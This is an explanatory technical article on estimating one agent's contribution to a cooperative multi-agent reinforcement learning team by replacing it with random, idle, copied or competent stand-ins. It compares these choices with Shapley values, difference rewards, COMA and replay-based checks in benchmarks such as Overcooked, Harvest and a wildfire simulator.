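# Measuring One Agent's Contribution to Team Cooperation by Swapping It Out in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

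## What is measured, and the terms used to describe it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns what to do from numerical rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment. In the fully cooperative case, they all share one reward. This reward measures how well the team does, but not how much each member contributes. One way to estimate a member's contribution is to replace it with another agent, often one that acts at random, then run the task again and see how far the reward falls.

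Suppose two agents must each escape a maze. The mazes are identical and separate, so neither agent can see, help or hinder the other. Escaping scores 1 and failing scores 0, but both agents receive the average of the two results as their reward. Agent A gets out nine times in ten and agent B three times in ten, so their team averages 0.6. Agents C and D each get out six times in ten, so their team also averages 0.6. The team score therefore doesn't distinguish between the two teams, or between A and B. Now suppose we replace each member in turn with a random agent that gets out one time in ten.

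| Team | Score | Score with the first member replaced | Score with the second member replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.2 (a fall of 0.4) | 0.5 (a fall of 0.1) |
| C and D | 0.6 | 0.35 (a fall of 0.25) | 0.35 (a fall of 0.25) |

The replacements show that A is worth four times as much to its team as B, while C and D are worth the same. The team score did not show this. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) uses a similar pair of mazes, without the numbers, to make a different point, discussed below. Most of the terms that follow come from this paper, which dates from 2014, although the copy in circulation is dated 2018.

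Developers still train large teams on a pooled signal of this kind. *s³* (2026), a method for training swarms of language-model agents, compares whole teams that attempt the same problem, then gives every message, move and piece of private reasoning within a team the same credit, without estimating each agent's contribution. This can work for training because, over many teams, useful actions should appear more often in the better ones. But shared credit is little help to somebody who wants to know what one finished agent adds to a team.

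### Slots, policies, teams and line-ups

An environment has a fixed number of places for agents, called slots. At every step, the agent in a slot receives an observation, takes an action and then gets a reward. Slots can differ in what an agent can observe and do, as a goalkeeper's position differs from a striker's. The agents are not part of the environment, so an experimenter can replace one without changing anything else.

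An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. It assigns a probability to each available action, given the agent's past observations, actions and rewards. A random agent gives every available action the same probability, regardless of this history.

An episode is one run of the environment from its starting position to a last step. In the predator-prey game of Insa Cabrera (2016), in *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence*, three predators chase a prey around a four-by-four grid, and an episode lasts six steps. Policies and environments both involve chance, so a single episode says little. The quantity to compare is the expected average reward, written R: take the mean reward per step over an episode, then average that over all the ways in which chance could have turned out. For an episode of K steps with rewards r₁ to r_K,

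R = E[(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K].

The 2014 definition also allows a discount factor, which makes early steps count more than late ones, but by default all steps count equally. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, so does R.

Two slots belong to the same team if their rewards are identical at every step. A year later, *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) added that this must hold "whatever the agents present in the environment". Without that condition, two slots could count as a team because they happened to receive the same rewards with one pair of agents, even if they would receive different rewards with another. This definition is stricter than everyday usage. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects can cooperate by keeping silent, but each is a team of one because they may receive different sentences. Agents can form and break alliances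 during a game but cannot change teams. Where a game produces separate rewards for each member, Insa Cabrera computes the team reward as their mean and gives that to every member, as in the mazes.

A line-up is the ordered list of agents that fill all the slots in one run. The line-up (A, B) puts A in slot 1 and B in slot 2, and R(A, B) is its expected average reward. The same agent may appear twice, so (A, A) is a valid line-up. A line-up pattern leaves one or more slots open, each marked with a star. The pattern (*, B) has B in slot 2 and leaves slot 1 open. The five-a-side robot soccer that Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo analyse has ten slots in two teams, so a pattern with one open slot names the agents in the other nine.

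### Refilling one slot

Measuring a contribution takes one pattern and two line-ups. The evaluator leaves one slot open, fills it once with the agent under study (the focal agent) and once with a replacement policy, and subtracts:

replacement difference = R(focal agent, others) − R(replacement policy, others).

The environment, the slot and the other agents' policies are the same on both sides of the comparison, but the other agents' behaviour can differ because their observations change. Suppose B's policy is to wait beside a heavy crate until another agent takes the other end, and then to lift. B lifts when paired with a competent A, but mostly stands and waits when a random agent takes A's place. The replacement difference therefore includes the lifting that B does because A is there. This is correct for measuring what A's presence changes, but not for measuring how much of the work A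 did itself.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define an "action dependency" that measures how strongly an agent reacts to the agents around it by comparing the sequences of actions it produces in different line-ups. The dependency is zero in the two mazes, because neither agent ever perceives the other, and large with the crate.

When agents learn during the run, "the same policy" could mean either a trained agent with its learning switched off or an agent that starts learning afresh with each new partner. The learning agent counts as a single policy even while its behavior changes, because the formal definition lets a policy depend on the whole history. An experiment with the trained agent measures what the focal agent contributes to a team that has finished training, while one with the learning agent also includes its effect on what the others learn. Either can be worth running, but a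 report of the result has to state which was used.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) also applies a similar subtraction to teams of language models, under the older name "difference reward". The difference reward is the team's objective at a given turn minus its value with one agent neutralised and the rest left in place.

In the maze results, the falls of 0.4 and 0.1 sum to 0.5, as do the two falls of 0.25, and 0.5 is the gap between either team (0.6) and a pair of random agents (0.1). The falls add up to this gap because the mazes are separate, but in most tasks they would not. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that one fixed number per agent can account for a team's results only if the agents do not interact. Otherwise an agent's contribution depends on which others are present,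 so a replacement difference applies only to the teammates it was measured with. The Shapley value, which *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses to share credit among a language model's sampled answers, deals with this by averaging a member's marginal contribution over every order in which the team could be assembled.

### Where the approach came from

The vocabulary, and the habit of using a random agent as the point of comparison, come from a group at the Universitat Politècnica de València that wanted to measure intelligence rather than divide up credit. An earlier test, meant to suit any kind of agent, had given humans and fairly simple learning algorithms similar scores, and the researchers suspected that this was partly because the test included no other agents. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018) added other agents in *On the influence of intelligence in (social)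 intelligence testing environments*, work from 2012 that was recirculated with the later date. They also presented on the subject at the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence, in *On Measuring Social Intelligence* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012).

The test space had nine cells, in which one special agent left positive rewards and another left negative ones. Agents kept the rewards they collected in the competitive setting, while in the cooperative setting they all received the average. When three learning algorithms shared the space with a random agent, the average result was worse under cooperation than under competition. The proposed explanation is that an agent has difficulty judging whether its last move was good when its reward also depends on what the others did.

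A further experiment set a team of two identical learners against another such pair. Within a team, one member typically collected about 0.13 per step and the other close to 0. The researchers could not say what role the second one played; it may have been useless, or it may have kept rivals away from the rewards. Knowing each agent's rewards therefore did not settle who contributed what, but replacing the lower-scoring agent would have helped. The gap calls for some caution because the plot lists the better result in each team first and the worse one second, and sorting two noisy results this way produces a gap even between equal agents.

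Building on these experiments, the 2014 paper defines an agent's social intelligence as its expected average reward across a set of environments, slots and line-up patterns, with a weight for each. This score does not isolate the agent's contribution, since a mediocre agent with excellent partners will score well. Subtracting a replacement policy's score from the focal agent's, using the same weights, gives the replacement difference averaged over teammates and positions. The swap measure thus follows quite directly from this definition, perhaps more directly than from the score that sounds most like it.

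That score is cooperative anticipation, or ACoop, which compares what two teammates earn together with what each earns when paired with a random agent. It is one of a list of properties that Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo drew up for another purpose, judging whether an environment and the agents in it are suitable for testing social intelligence. They applied the list to matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma, predator-prey, Pac-Man and robot soccer. Cooperative anticipation cannot be calculated for the first two, where no agent has a teammate. The values depend on the environment, the agents being evaluated and the agents around them, so a high value describes all three together.

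The authors state that their properties do not show what agents contribute to their teams' rewards, and that a property scaled from −1 to 1, such as cooperative anticipation, indicates what kind of testbed one has, not how good anything is. They are less careful in their summary table, which describes the top value as every evaluated agent perfectly anticipating its partners. That sounds very much like a grade. ACoop can be used to grade an agent, but this further step needs its own justification. One reason, given in the 2015 paper, is that unless a test isolates the ability of interest, nobody can tell which part of a result comes from that ability. For example, an agent may score well beside its partner because it is quick or because it knows the map.

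The 2016 thesis collected the programme's work, from the first experiments to the properties. The purpose was still to assess testbeds, but the definition of anticipation changed, so anticipation figures computed from the 2014 and 2016 texts are not interchangeable.

### Three meanings of "cooperative contribution"

People who ask how much an agent contributes to cooperation may be asking any of three questions. The simplest is whether the agent raises the team's reward. The replacement difference measures this relative to the chosen stand-in and teammates, regardless of how the agent does it.

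Coordination is a narrower concept, which Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe as the case where agents can get good rewards only by performing some actions together, as when two agents must lift a crate that neither can lift alone. In their example of two separate mazes, pooling the rewards makes each agent's reward depend on the other's performance, but involves no social behaviour. Agent A has a replacement difference of 0.4 without coordinating with anyone. A good crate-lifter could also have a difference of 0.4, so the figure alone does not distinguish the two.

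"Cooperative" can also mean giving up something of one's own to help others, as it often does when said of a person. The Valencia group deliberately excludes this sense, and does not count an agent as socially intelligent if it is generous or sociable but performs poorly. Such a sacrifice cannot appear in the rewards of a team as they define it, because all members always receive the same reward. It becomes visible only when someone records the individual rewards behind the shared one. In the thesis, Insa Cabrera had to give the learning agents access to those individual rewards to build a "merciful" agent, which tries to raise the lowest individual reward in its team. The thesis also has a "communal" agent that pursues the team reward and a "selfish" one that pursues its own.

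The way a team combines its members' rewards can also make cooperation hard to distinguish from selflessness. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues considered replacing the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which is zero if any member collects nothing. If a strong agent that collects 0.8 beside a weak one that collects 0 holds back so that they collect 0.5 and 0.2, the ordinary average drops from 0.4 to 0.35, but the geometric mean rises from 0 to about 0.32. The researchers thought that using the geometric mean would go beyond pure cooperation into "selflessness", and they kept the ordinary average.

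## Choosing the policy that takes the agent's place

A replacement difference depends on which policy the evaluator puts in the focal agent's place. Suppose a team scores 0.6 with the focal agent, 0.5 with an idle agent instead, and −0.2 with a random one. The focal agent's contribution is then 0.1 measured against the idle agent and 0.8 measured against the random one. Both figures are correct. They differ by 0.7 because the team does that much worse with a random agent than with an idle one, regardless of how good the focal agent is. If the team scored 0.65 with an earlier version of the focal agent, the contribution measured against that version would be −0.05.

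### Four kinds of stand-in

| Stand-in | What it does in the slot | Question that the difference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Picks every available action with equal probability | How much better is the agent than undirected activity, including any damage such activity does? |
| Idle agent | Does nothing at every step | What does the team gain because the agent acts at all? |
| Copied action | Repeats whatever action a teammate chooses | What does the team gain because the agent chooses for its own situation? |
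| Competent reference | Follows an earlier version, a weaker model or a policy from the partner pool | What does the team gain or lose by using this agent rather than the alternative? |

A random agent needs no training and works in any environment with a list of actions, which is probably why cooperative anticipation uses one. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) also defines an agent's importance as the change in total reward when its actions become random. But a random agent can harm the team rather than simply contribute nothing. The inventors of cooperative anticipation warned that a random member can badly disrupt a team of three or more when the task requires all of them to coordinate. The disruption also depends on which actions the programmer listed. If half of them are harmful, a random agent does harm half the time,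 and almost any competent agent looks valuable by comparison.

An idle agent avoids this. In *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023) use one to compute a measure called Agent Importance. They tested it on a foraging game in which three agents had fixed levels of 1, 2 and 3, and agents with higher levels could collect more of the food. The measure ranked the agents correctly and got the sizes of their contributions roughly right. The drawbacks they name are that an idle agent still takes up space and appears in the others' observations, and that some simulators have no action for doing nothing. There they suggest using random actions, or a policy trained to choose actions with minimal effect.

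How closely an idle agent resembles an absent one depends on the layout. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee et al., 2021) uses five kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks deliver as many soups as they can. In the "cramped" kitchen, the cooks can block each other, so an idle cook is an obstacle. In the "forced" kitchen, one cook can only pass ingredients and dishes to the other, who can only cook and deliver. If either cook is idle, the team delivers nothing, so each gets credit for the whole score.

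When the agents are language models, the operator can often leave one out altogether. For cases where the other agents expect output from it, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a minimal stand-in for each role, such as a database agent that always returns an empty table.

Copying a teammate's action is the oddest of the four choices, because the action suits the teammate's position and not the stand-in's. If a teammate west of an apple tree steps east to reach it, a stand-in east of the tree also steps east and walks away from it. *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) adapted this choice from methods that explain a model's prediction by replacing one input with a value from another example. A copy of the teammate's policy belongs with the competent references instead, because it responds to the stand-in's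 own observations.

Almost any policy can serve as a competent reference, including a self-interested one where agents have their own rewards. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) leaves the choice of baseline to the user, giving as examples a random policy, inaction and an earlier, inferior policy. In a conceptual paper with no experiments, Yang and colleagues argue that the choice matters most in teams of specialists, because a replacement that is too weak makes specialists look disproportionately valuable and one that is too strong hides what they add. They suggest using a replacement with the same specialty, such as a smaller chemistry model in place of a large one.

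If the evaluator draws the stand-in from the same pool as the candidates, with the same weights, each candidate's contribution is its score minus the pool's mean score. The contributions in any given slot therefore average exactly zero, and a negative one means that the candidate is below average, not that it harms the team.

### Where the choice drops out

For one common purpose the stand-in makes no difference. Let a and b be two candidates for the same slot, o the teammates, and ρ the replacement policy. Their replacement differences are

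D(a) = R(a, o) − R(ρ, o)

D(b) = R(b, o) − R(ρ, o)

and subtracting one from the other gives

D(a) − D(b) = R(a, o) − R(b, o).

The term with ρ cancels. It also cancels when the evaluator averages over many sets of teammates, provided that both candidates face the same sets with the same weights, because the average of R(ρ, o) is then the same for both. So the replacement policy doesn't affect the order of the candidates or the gap between them. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two agents to put in a slot can skip the replacement runs and compare the scores directly.

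The ratio between two contributions, however, depends on the replacement policy. Suppose a second candidate scores 0.55 where the first scores 0.6. Against the idle agent, their contributions are 0.05 and 0.1, so the first looks twice as valuable. Against the random agent, they are 0.75 and 0.8, so the first looks only about 7% more valuable. The replacement can also change a contribution's sign. Both contributions are negative against the earlier version, which scored 0.65. Even a random agent can be the better partner if the focal agent gets in its teammates' way.

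Nor does the result cover comparisons between members of one team, who occupy different slots. There it is the real team's score that drops out, because it is the first term of both differences. What remains is the gap between the team's score with the stand-in in one slot and its score with the stand-in in the other. Imagine a soccer team that scores 0.6 at full strength:

| Stand-in | Score without the goalkeeper | Score without the striker | Goalkeeper's contribution | Striker's contribution |
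|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle agent | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Random agent | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The choice of replacement policy can change which agent ranks first. The goalkeeper ranks first when replacements are idle, because an idle goalkeeper lets in nearly every shot and an idle striker does no active harm. The striker ranks first when replacements act randomly, because a random striker gives the ball away, while a random goalkeeper blocks some shots by chance. In the two separate mazes described earlier, A ranks above B with either replacement because the mazes are identical, but the ratio between them changes. A is worth four times as much as B if the replacement is a random agent that escapes one time in ten. If the replacement never escapes, the falls are 0.45 for A and 0.15 for B, so A is worth three times as much. Comparisons across tasks have the same weakness, since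 a random agent may do tolerably in one task and terribly in another.

The cancellation has a counterpart in training. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when its reward exceeds some baseline. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a baseline b has no effect on the expected adjustment if it does not depend on the agent's own action. Write π(a) for the probability of action a, and ∇ for the rate of change as training alters the agent's parameters. The baseline's expected effect is

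b Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Developers can therefore choose the baseline for another purpose, which is to make the adjustments less noisy. An evaluator who wants to state what an agent is worth has no such freedom, because the baseline sets the zero of the scale.

### Three stand-ins in two games

Heuillet and colleagues tried idle agents, random agents and copied actions as stand-ins on the same trained teams. They estimated each agent's Shapley value from 1,000 samples. For each sample, they drew a random subset of the team, ran one episode with the agent and one without it, and took the difference in team reward. Stand-ins filled all the remaining slots, so an episode could contain several of them.

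The researchers first used a predator-prey game with three predators and one prey. Predators gain reward for catching the prey and lose some for hitting an obstacle or the edge of the screen. The researchers trained five sets of agents with the same settings. The three predators were equally fast, but some caught the prey more often than others, and those with more catches had higher Shapley values. In a second experiment, the predators' speeds were 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, and the prey's was 1.3. The Shapley values again rose with the number of catches.

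The sampled Shapley values differed from exact ones, computed from 1,000 episodes per subset, by 5% on average in the first experiment and by 8% for the two faster predators in the second. The error for the slowest predator was 53%, but its Shapley value was close to zero, so the absolute error was small.

In the second game, Harvest, six agents gather apples on a 39-by-15 map that starts with 159 of them. A tree that loses all its apples stops producing, so greedy picking hurts everyone. With idle stand-ins, five agents had nearly equal values and the sixth's was near zero. This agent wandered without picking anything and sometimes walked into the border, which reduces reward. When the researchers removed it from the map entirely, the team's reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' values hardly changed, so for this agent, at least, using an idle stand-in had the same result as removing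 it.

The three stand-ins produced broadly similar rankings of the agents but different values for each agent's contribution. In Harvest, values from idle stand-ins differed from those from copied actions by 73.1 units of reward on average, while values from random and copied actions differed by 20.5. The first gap is large, since five productive agents sharing a reward of 450 would account for about 90 each. The rankings may have been similar because all the Harvest agents have the same abilities and job, so a stand-in does about equally well in any of their places. The cancellation result does not guarantee similar rankings here, because the agents were in different slots.

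Heuillet and colleagues judged the idle agent the most faithful stand-in in these games. They argued that randomly moving agents run into borders and destroy trees, and that these penalties lower the team's reward and hence the Shapley values. The last step is doubtful, because exact Shapley values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward of a team made up entirely of stand-ins. The full team's reward is the same whichever stand-in is used, so lower values with random agents imply that an all-random team earns more than an all-idle one. This is quite plausible in Harvest, where idle agents collect nothing and random agents come across some apples, and it would explain the lower values.

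Each stand-in defines its own Shapley value, and the study did not compare the sizes of the three sets of values with any independent measure. Mahjoub and colleagues therefore overstated the result when they later cited the study as showing that idle agents give the most accurate approximation of the true Shapley value.

### Removing an agent or replacing its model

More recent work mostly treats each stand-in as measuring something different, instead of searching for the most faithful one. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of language-model agents on four benchmarks covering Minecraft-style crafting, office work, document research and programming. They compared removing an agent with replacing its underlying model while keeping its role, instructions and tools. In the main experiments, every agent ran on GPT-5.4, and the replacement was GPT-OSS-120B,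 an open-weight model from the same developer.

For the crafting benchmark, a score measured how evenly importance was spread across the agents, from 0 (one agent has all of it) to 1 (all have the same amount). Some teams had an orchestrator, an agent that hands out subtasks and assembles the answer. When the workers communicated only through the orchestrator, the score was 0.58 for removal and 0.93 for model replacement. Removal concentrates importance in the orchestrator because the team can hardly function without one, whereas a different model in the same role still hands out the work. Among agents that shared their findings as peers, importance was spread more evenly under removal (0.71) than under replacement (0.47). Among agents that worked independently, the two scores were almost equal.

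The choice of stand-in can change which agents look important, and not only the size of their measured contributions, as in Harvest. This matters a great deal when the team's cooperation depends on one slot, but may not matter much when every agent has the same job.

Competent stand-ins are also hard to calibrate. Lu and colleagues found that performance did not rise steadily with the size of the replacement model, so an evaluator cannot get a slightly weaker stand-in just by choosing a smaller model. Sometimes the stand-in was better than the original. On the office benchmark, they replaced the models of the one to three agents with the largest gains predicted from their measurements, and the success rate rose by 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points. In a medical consultation team, replacing the models of three agents raised the score for ethical reasoning by 4 points, while removing three agents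 lowered it by 4.6.

There seems to be no reliable substitute for running the team again. One shortcut is to ask a language model how the team would have done without a given agent. On the crafting benchmark, these judgements were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the judge predicted success where the run failed. More capable judges were not consistently more accurate.

Their most useful result for choosing a stand-in is about deciding which agent's instructions to rewrite. The average success rate after the rewrite was 44.2% when they chose the agent by the effect of removing it, and 48% to 49% when they chose it by the effect of the rewrite itself. By the same logic, someone deciding whether to switch an agent off should compare it with an idle or absent one, and someone deciding whether to pay for a new version should compare it with the old one.

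### Teammates that have never met the stand-in

A stand-in can also lower the score because the teammates have not learned to work with it. In self-play, a common training method, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, so it may never encounter a partner that behaves differently or plays badly.

Strouse and colleagues measured the effect of this in Overcooked. They trained 32 agents in self-play and saved each one at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained one type of cook with partners from all three stages and another with only the fully trained partners. Finally, they paired both types with partners that neither had met. The table gives the average number of soups each pair delivered in an episode of 540 steps.

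| New partner | Cook trained with partners at all stages | Cook trained only with fully trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed group of self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 2.6 | 5.9 |

The bottom row is a replacement difference, with the mixed group as the focal agents and the untrained agents as stand-ins. (An untrained network is about as unskilled as a random agent, though it may favour some actions.) The partners appear to contribute more than twice as much in the second column, but they are the same in both, so the extra 3.3 deliveries come from the cook. Both differences are probably too low because the mixed group includes some untrained agents, but this does not affect the conclusion. One cook still manages 8.6 deliveries beside an untrained partner, which is most of the job, so the cook that manages only 1.0 is failing for some reason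 other than the loss of a skilled partner's work.

Even an idle or absent stand-in can leave the other agents in a situation they weren't trained for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) trained drones to collect data, then made some of them fail mid-episode. As failures became more likely, the success rate fell sharply for a policy trained with a fixed team of five but stayed high for one trained with varying team sizes.

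Competent agents can also cooperate badly with partners they did not train with. For example, two agents that meet head-on can pass each other on the left or on the right, but they must choose the same side. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that agents may fail to cooperate even with others trained by the same algorithm from a different random starting point. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), self-play agents scored almost as well with independently trained partners as with their own in two of the kitchens, but in the others many pairings scored poorly and some failed completely. Clashing conventions were not the main cause, since most of these kitchens allow few alternatives and the agents did much better with unfamiliar partners after training from a wider range of starting situations.

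*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still describes failure with new partners as a known weakness of self-play, but the failure is not universal. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites earlier findings that a win rate of 100% can drop to 0% with new teammates, then reports that agents trained with one common method work well with new teammates. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), five independently trained driving agents did about as well with one another as with copies of themselves. An evaluator therefore has to test for the problem, for instance by pairing the same stand-in with more adaptable teammates, as the Overcooked comparison does.

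Whether to correct for the teammates' collapse depends on the purpose of the measurement. The collapse is part of the answer if an operator wants to know what will happen when an agent breaks down, but it inflates the result if the aim is to judge the agent's skill.

When two candidates for the same slot are compared against the same stand-in, the stand-in's effect cancels out, including any trouble the teammates have working with it. The comparison still depends on how well the teammates work with each candidate. A candidate that trained with them shares their habits, so it may outscore an equally skilled one that didn't, whichever stand-in the evaluator chooses.

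## Replacing a whole policy or a single action

In the swaps described so far, the stand-in replaces the agent for the whole episode. An evaluator can also replace the agent for a few steps, or change one action and then return control to the agent. These shorter swaps measure something different, and their results can be far from the whole-episode result even without randomness.

Suppose agent A looks after a pen of sheep for five steps, starting with the gate open. A's policy is to shut the gate if it is open and otherwise stand guard beside it. At each step that ends with the gate open, one sheep gets out and the team loses 1 point. A shuts the gate at step 1, stands guard for the other four steps and loses no sheep. Now suppose an idle agent replaces A at some of the steps, while A's policy chooses the actions at the rest.

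| Steps given to the idle agent | Sheep lost |
|---|---|
| Step 1 only | 1 |
| Any one later step | 0 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Steps 2 to 5 | 0 |
| All five | 5 |

Over the whole episode, A is worth five sheep, or 1 point per step in average reward R. But its five actions, replaced one at a time, are worth 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Shutting the gate early makes the later actions unnecessary. If the early action is replaced, A shuts the gate a step later, so that action doesn't look very valuable either.

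Single-action differences can add up to the whole-episode difference, but only if the evaluator measures them in other situations. Let V(k) be the expected total reward when the stand-in plays the first k steps of an episode of K steps and the focal agent plays the rest. Then

V(0) − V(K) = [V(0) − V(1)] + [V(1) − V(2)] + … + [V(K−1) − V(K)].

In the sheep example, each bracket equals 1 and the sum is 5. The third bracket, for instance, is the value of A's action at step 3 when the idle agent has left the gate open until then. The zeros above came from situations in which A had already shut the gate.

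The result also depends on how long the evaluator watches after the change. If A shut the gate and then left for good, replacing its first action would still leave the team with one fewer sheep at step 1, but five fewer by the end of the episode.

Which replacement to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Somebody deciding whether to keep an agent needs the difference from replacing it for the whole episode. Somebody who wants to know how much a breakdown halfway through would hurt the team's performance needs to replace the agent from that point on. Single-action differences, which were developed for training, are also useful for finding the decisions that mattered.

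### Difference rewards and COMA

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, proposed rewarding each agent for the difference that its own action makes. They called this the "Wonderful Life" reward, and later authors call it the difference reward:

Dᵢ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ᵢ, cᵢ)).

Here s is the state of the environment, u lists the actions of all the agents, u₋ᵢ lists the actions of every agent except i, and cᵢ is a default action that replaces agent i's own. The same work distinguishes the reward r, which covers one moment, from an agent's "utility", which can depend on the agent's whole history.

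One test problem in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* has 168 agents deciding when to go to a bar that is no fun when overcrowded. A reward shared by 168 agents carries almost no information about any one agent's choice, and the subtraction removes much of the noise the others create. In a version with seven nights to choose from, the paper uses a row of seven zeros as the default action, as if the agent had picked no night.

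Any default action works for training, just as any stand-in works for comparing two candidates for one slot. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) added the "Aristocrat Utility", which compares the agent's action with its average action instead of a fixed default.

Computing the second term exactly takes an extra simulation for every agent at every step. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided this with a method called COMA. It trains a neural network, the critic, to predict Q(s, u), the total reward still to come when the agents take actions u in state s and then follow their policies. An agent's credit, or advantage, is

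Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | hᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, b)),

where b runs over the actions available to agent i, and πᵢ(b | hᵢ) is the probability that its policy gives to b after the history hᵢ. The formula has the same form as the Aristocrat Utility. Suppose a soccer player passes with probability 0.8 and shoots with probability 0.2, and the critic predicts a total of 5 after a pass and 10 after a shot. The average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, so passing gets a credit of −1 and shooting gets +4, and training makes shots more likely.

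COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and gives one prediction for each action of the agent in question, so COMA needs no extra simulations or default action. With eight agents and 20 actions each, the critic has 20 outputs instead of one for each of the 25.6 billion joint actions. In battles from the video game StarCraft, COMA did better on average than the similar methods Foerster and colleagues compared it with, and it became the standard example of learned credit.

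COMA's advantage cannot be used to measure an agent's contribution, because it compares the agent with its own usual behaviour rather than with a different policy, as a replacement difference does. Weighted by the agent's own action probabilities, the credits always average zero, however good or bad the agent is. In the example, 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. An agent that always takes the same action in a given situation gets zero credit for it, so A would get none for shutting the gate.

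### Fixed actions or fixed policies

Both formulas hold the other agents' actions fixed at the step in question. This is harmless if all agents act at the same time, because no agent could react to another's action within the step. It matters when the other agents can react to the change, either because the swap lasts more than one step or because the agents take turns.

Suppose A has a teammate, B, which feeds the sheep but shuts the gate if it is still open after one step. In the real run, A shuts the gate at once and B only ever feeds. If an evaluator replaces A with an idle agent and replays B's recorded actions, B keeps feeding and five sheep escape. If the evaluator instead lets B act on its fixed policy, B shuts the gate at step 2 and only one sheep escapes. A's contribution is 5 by the first method and 1 by the second.

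Holding teammates' actions fixed can also understate an agent's contribution. For example, suppose a lookout tells a runner which of two doors to take, and the right door earns 1 while the wrong one earns 0. If the lookout falls silent but the runner's recorded action stays the same, the runner still takes the right door, and the lookout appears to contribute nothing. If the runner's policy is held fixed instead, the runner has to guess and is right half the time, so the lookout is worth 0.5. Fixed actions give no credit for communication because a message can affect the result only through what other agents do.

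The replacement difference holds the teammates' policies fixed, so computing it requires running the teammates again. A difference that holds their actions fixed may need only a log of past episodes and a formula for the reward.

### Checking the estimates by replay

In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) returned to running the counterfactual, partly to check what critics like COMA's learn. The benchmark, FLARE, simulates a fire that spreads randomly across a 64-by-64 grid. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight it for up to 100 steps, and at each step every agent chooses one of 20 combinations of a move and a firefighting method. The program can return to any saved moment and replay it with a different action but the same random events, so luck does not affect the comparison.

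For training, the simulator replays each step without the water or firebreak that one agent has just applied. The agent's difference reward is the burning that this treatment prevented during the step. An agent gets no reward for repeating a teammate's treatment exactly. In 256 sampled cases, the one-step credit was the same whether Moghaddasi deleted the treatment, kept only the agent's move, or made the agent stay where it was. Staying put left the agent in a different position in 243 of those cases, so the three defaults could give different credit over a longer period.

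Moghaddasi trained teams with the same learning algorithm and four kinds of feedback, using eight random seeds for each kind, and tested every team on the same 30 new fires. The burn score is the time cells spent burning, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better.

| Feedback in training | Final burn score |
|---|---|
| Reward shared by the team | 26.6% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |
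| Number of cells the agent treated at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |

Difference rewards beat the shared reward in all eight pairs of runs with the same seed, by 5.8 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.7 to 7.7). They also beat the simple count of treated cells in all eight pairs. The lead over the shared reward grew when Moghaddasi made ground crews refill their water and let firebreaks start from burned ground, with difference rewards at 11.3% and the shared reward at 21.2%.

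However, the one-step replay misses benefits that come later. Much of a firebreak's benefit comes when the fire reaches it, perhaps many steps after a crew has cut it. The difference reward for cutting it misses that benefit, and later rewards do not make up for it because later replays leave the firebreak in place. In one fire that Moghaddasi had picked in advance for closer inspection, the ground crews trained on difference rewards favoured putting water directly on the fire. One would expect this from a reward that counts only immediate effects, although a single fire is not much evidence. Replaying several steps would credit firebreaks better, but nobody has yet tested this in FLARE.

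The second use of replay was to test the critics. For one agent at a saved moment, the simulator tried each of the 20 actions 16 times, running the episode to its end each time. Teammates' actions stayed fixed only for that step; afterward, every agent followed its policy and could react to the change. The four critics tested this way explained 91% to 95% of the variance in the team's total reward, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. It was up to 42 times too large when more replays made the replay-based reference less noisy.

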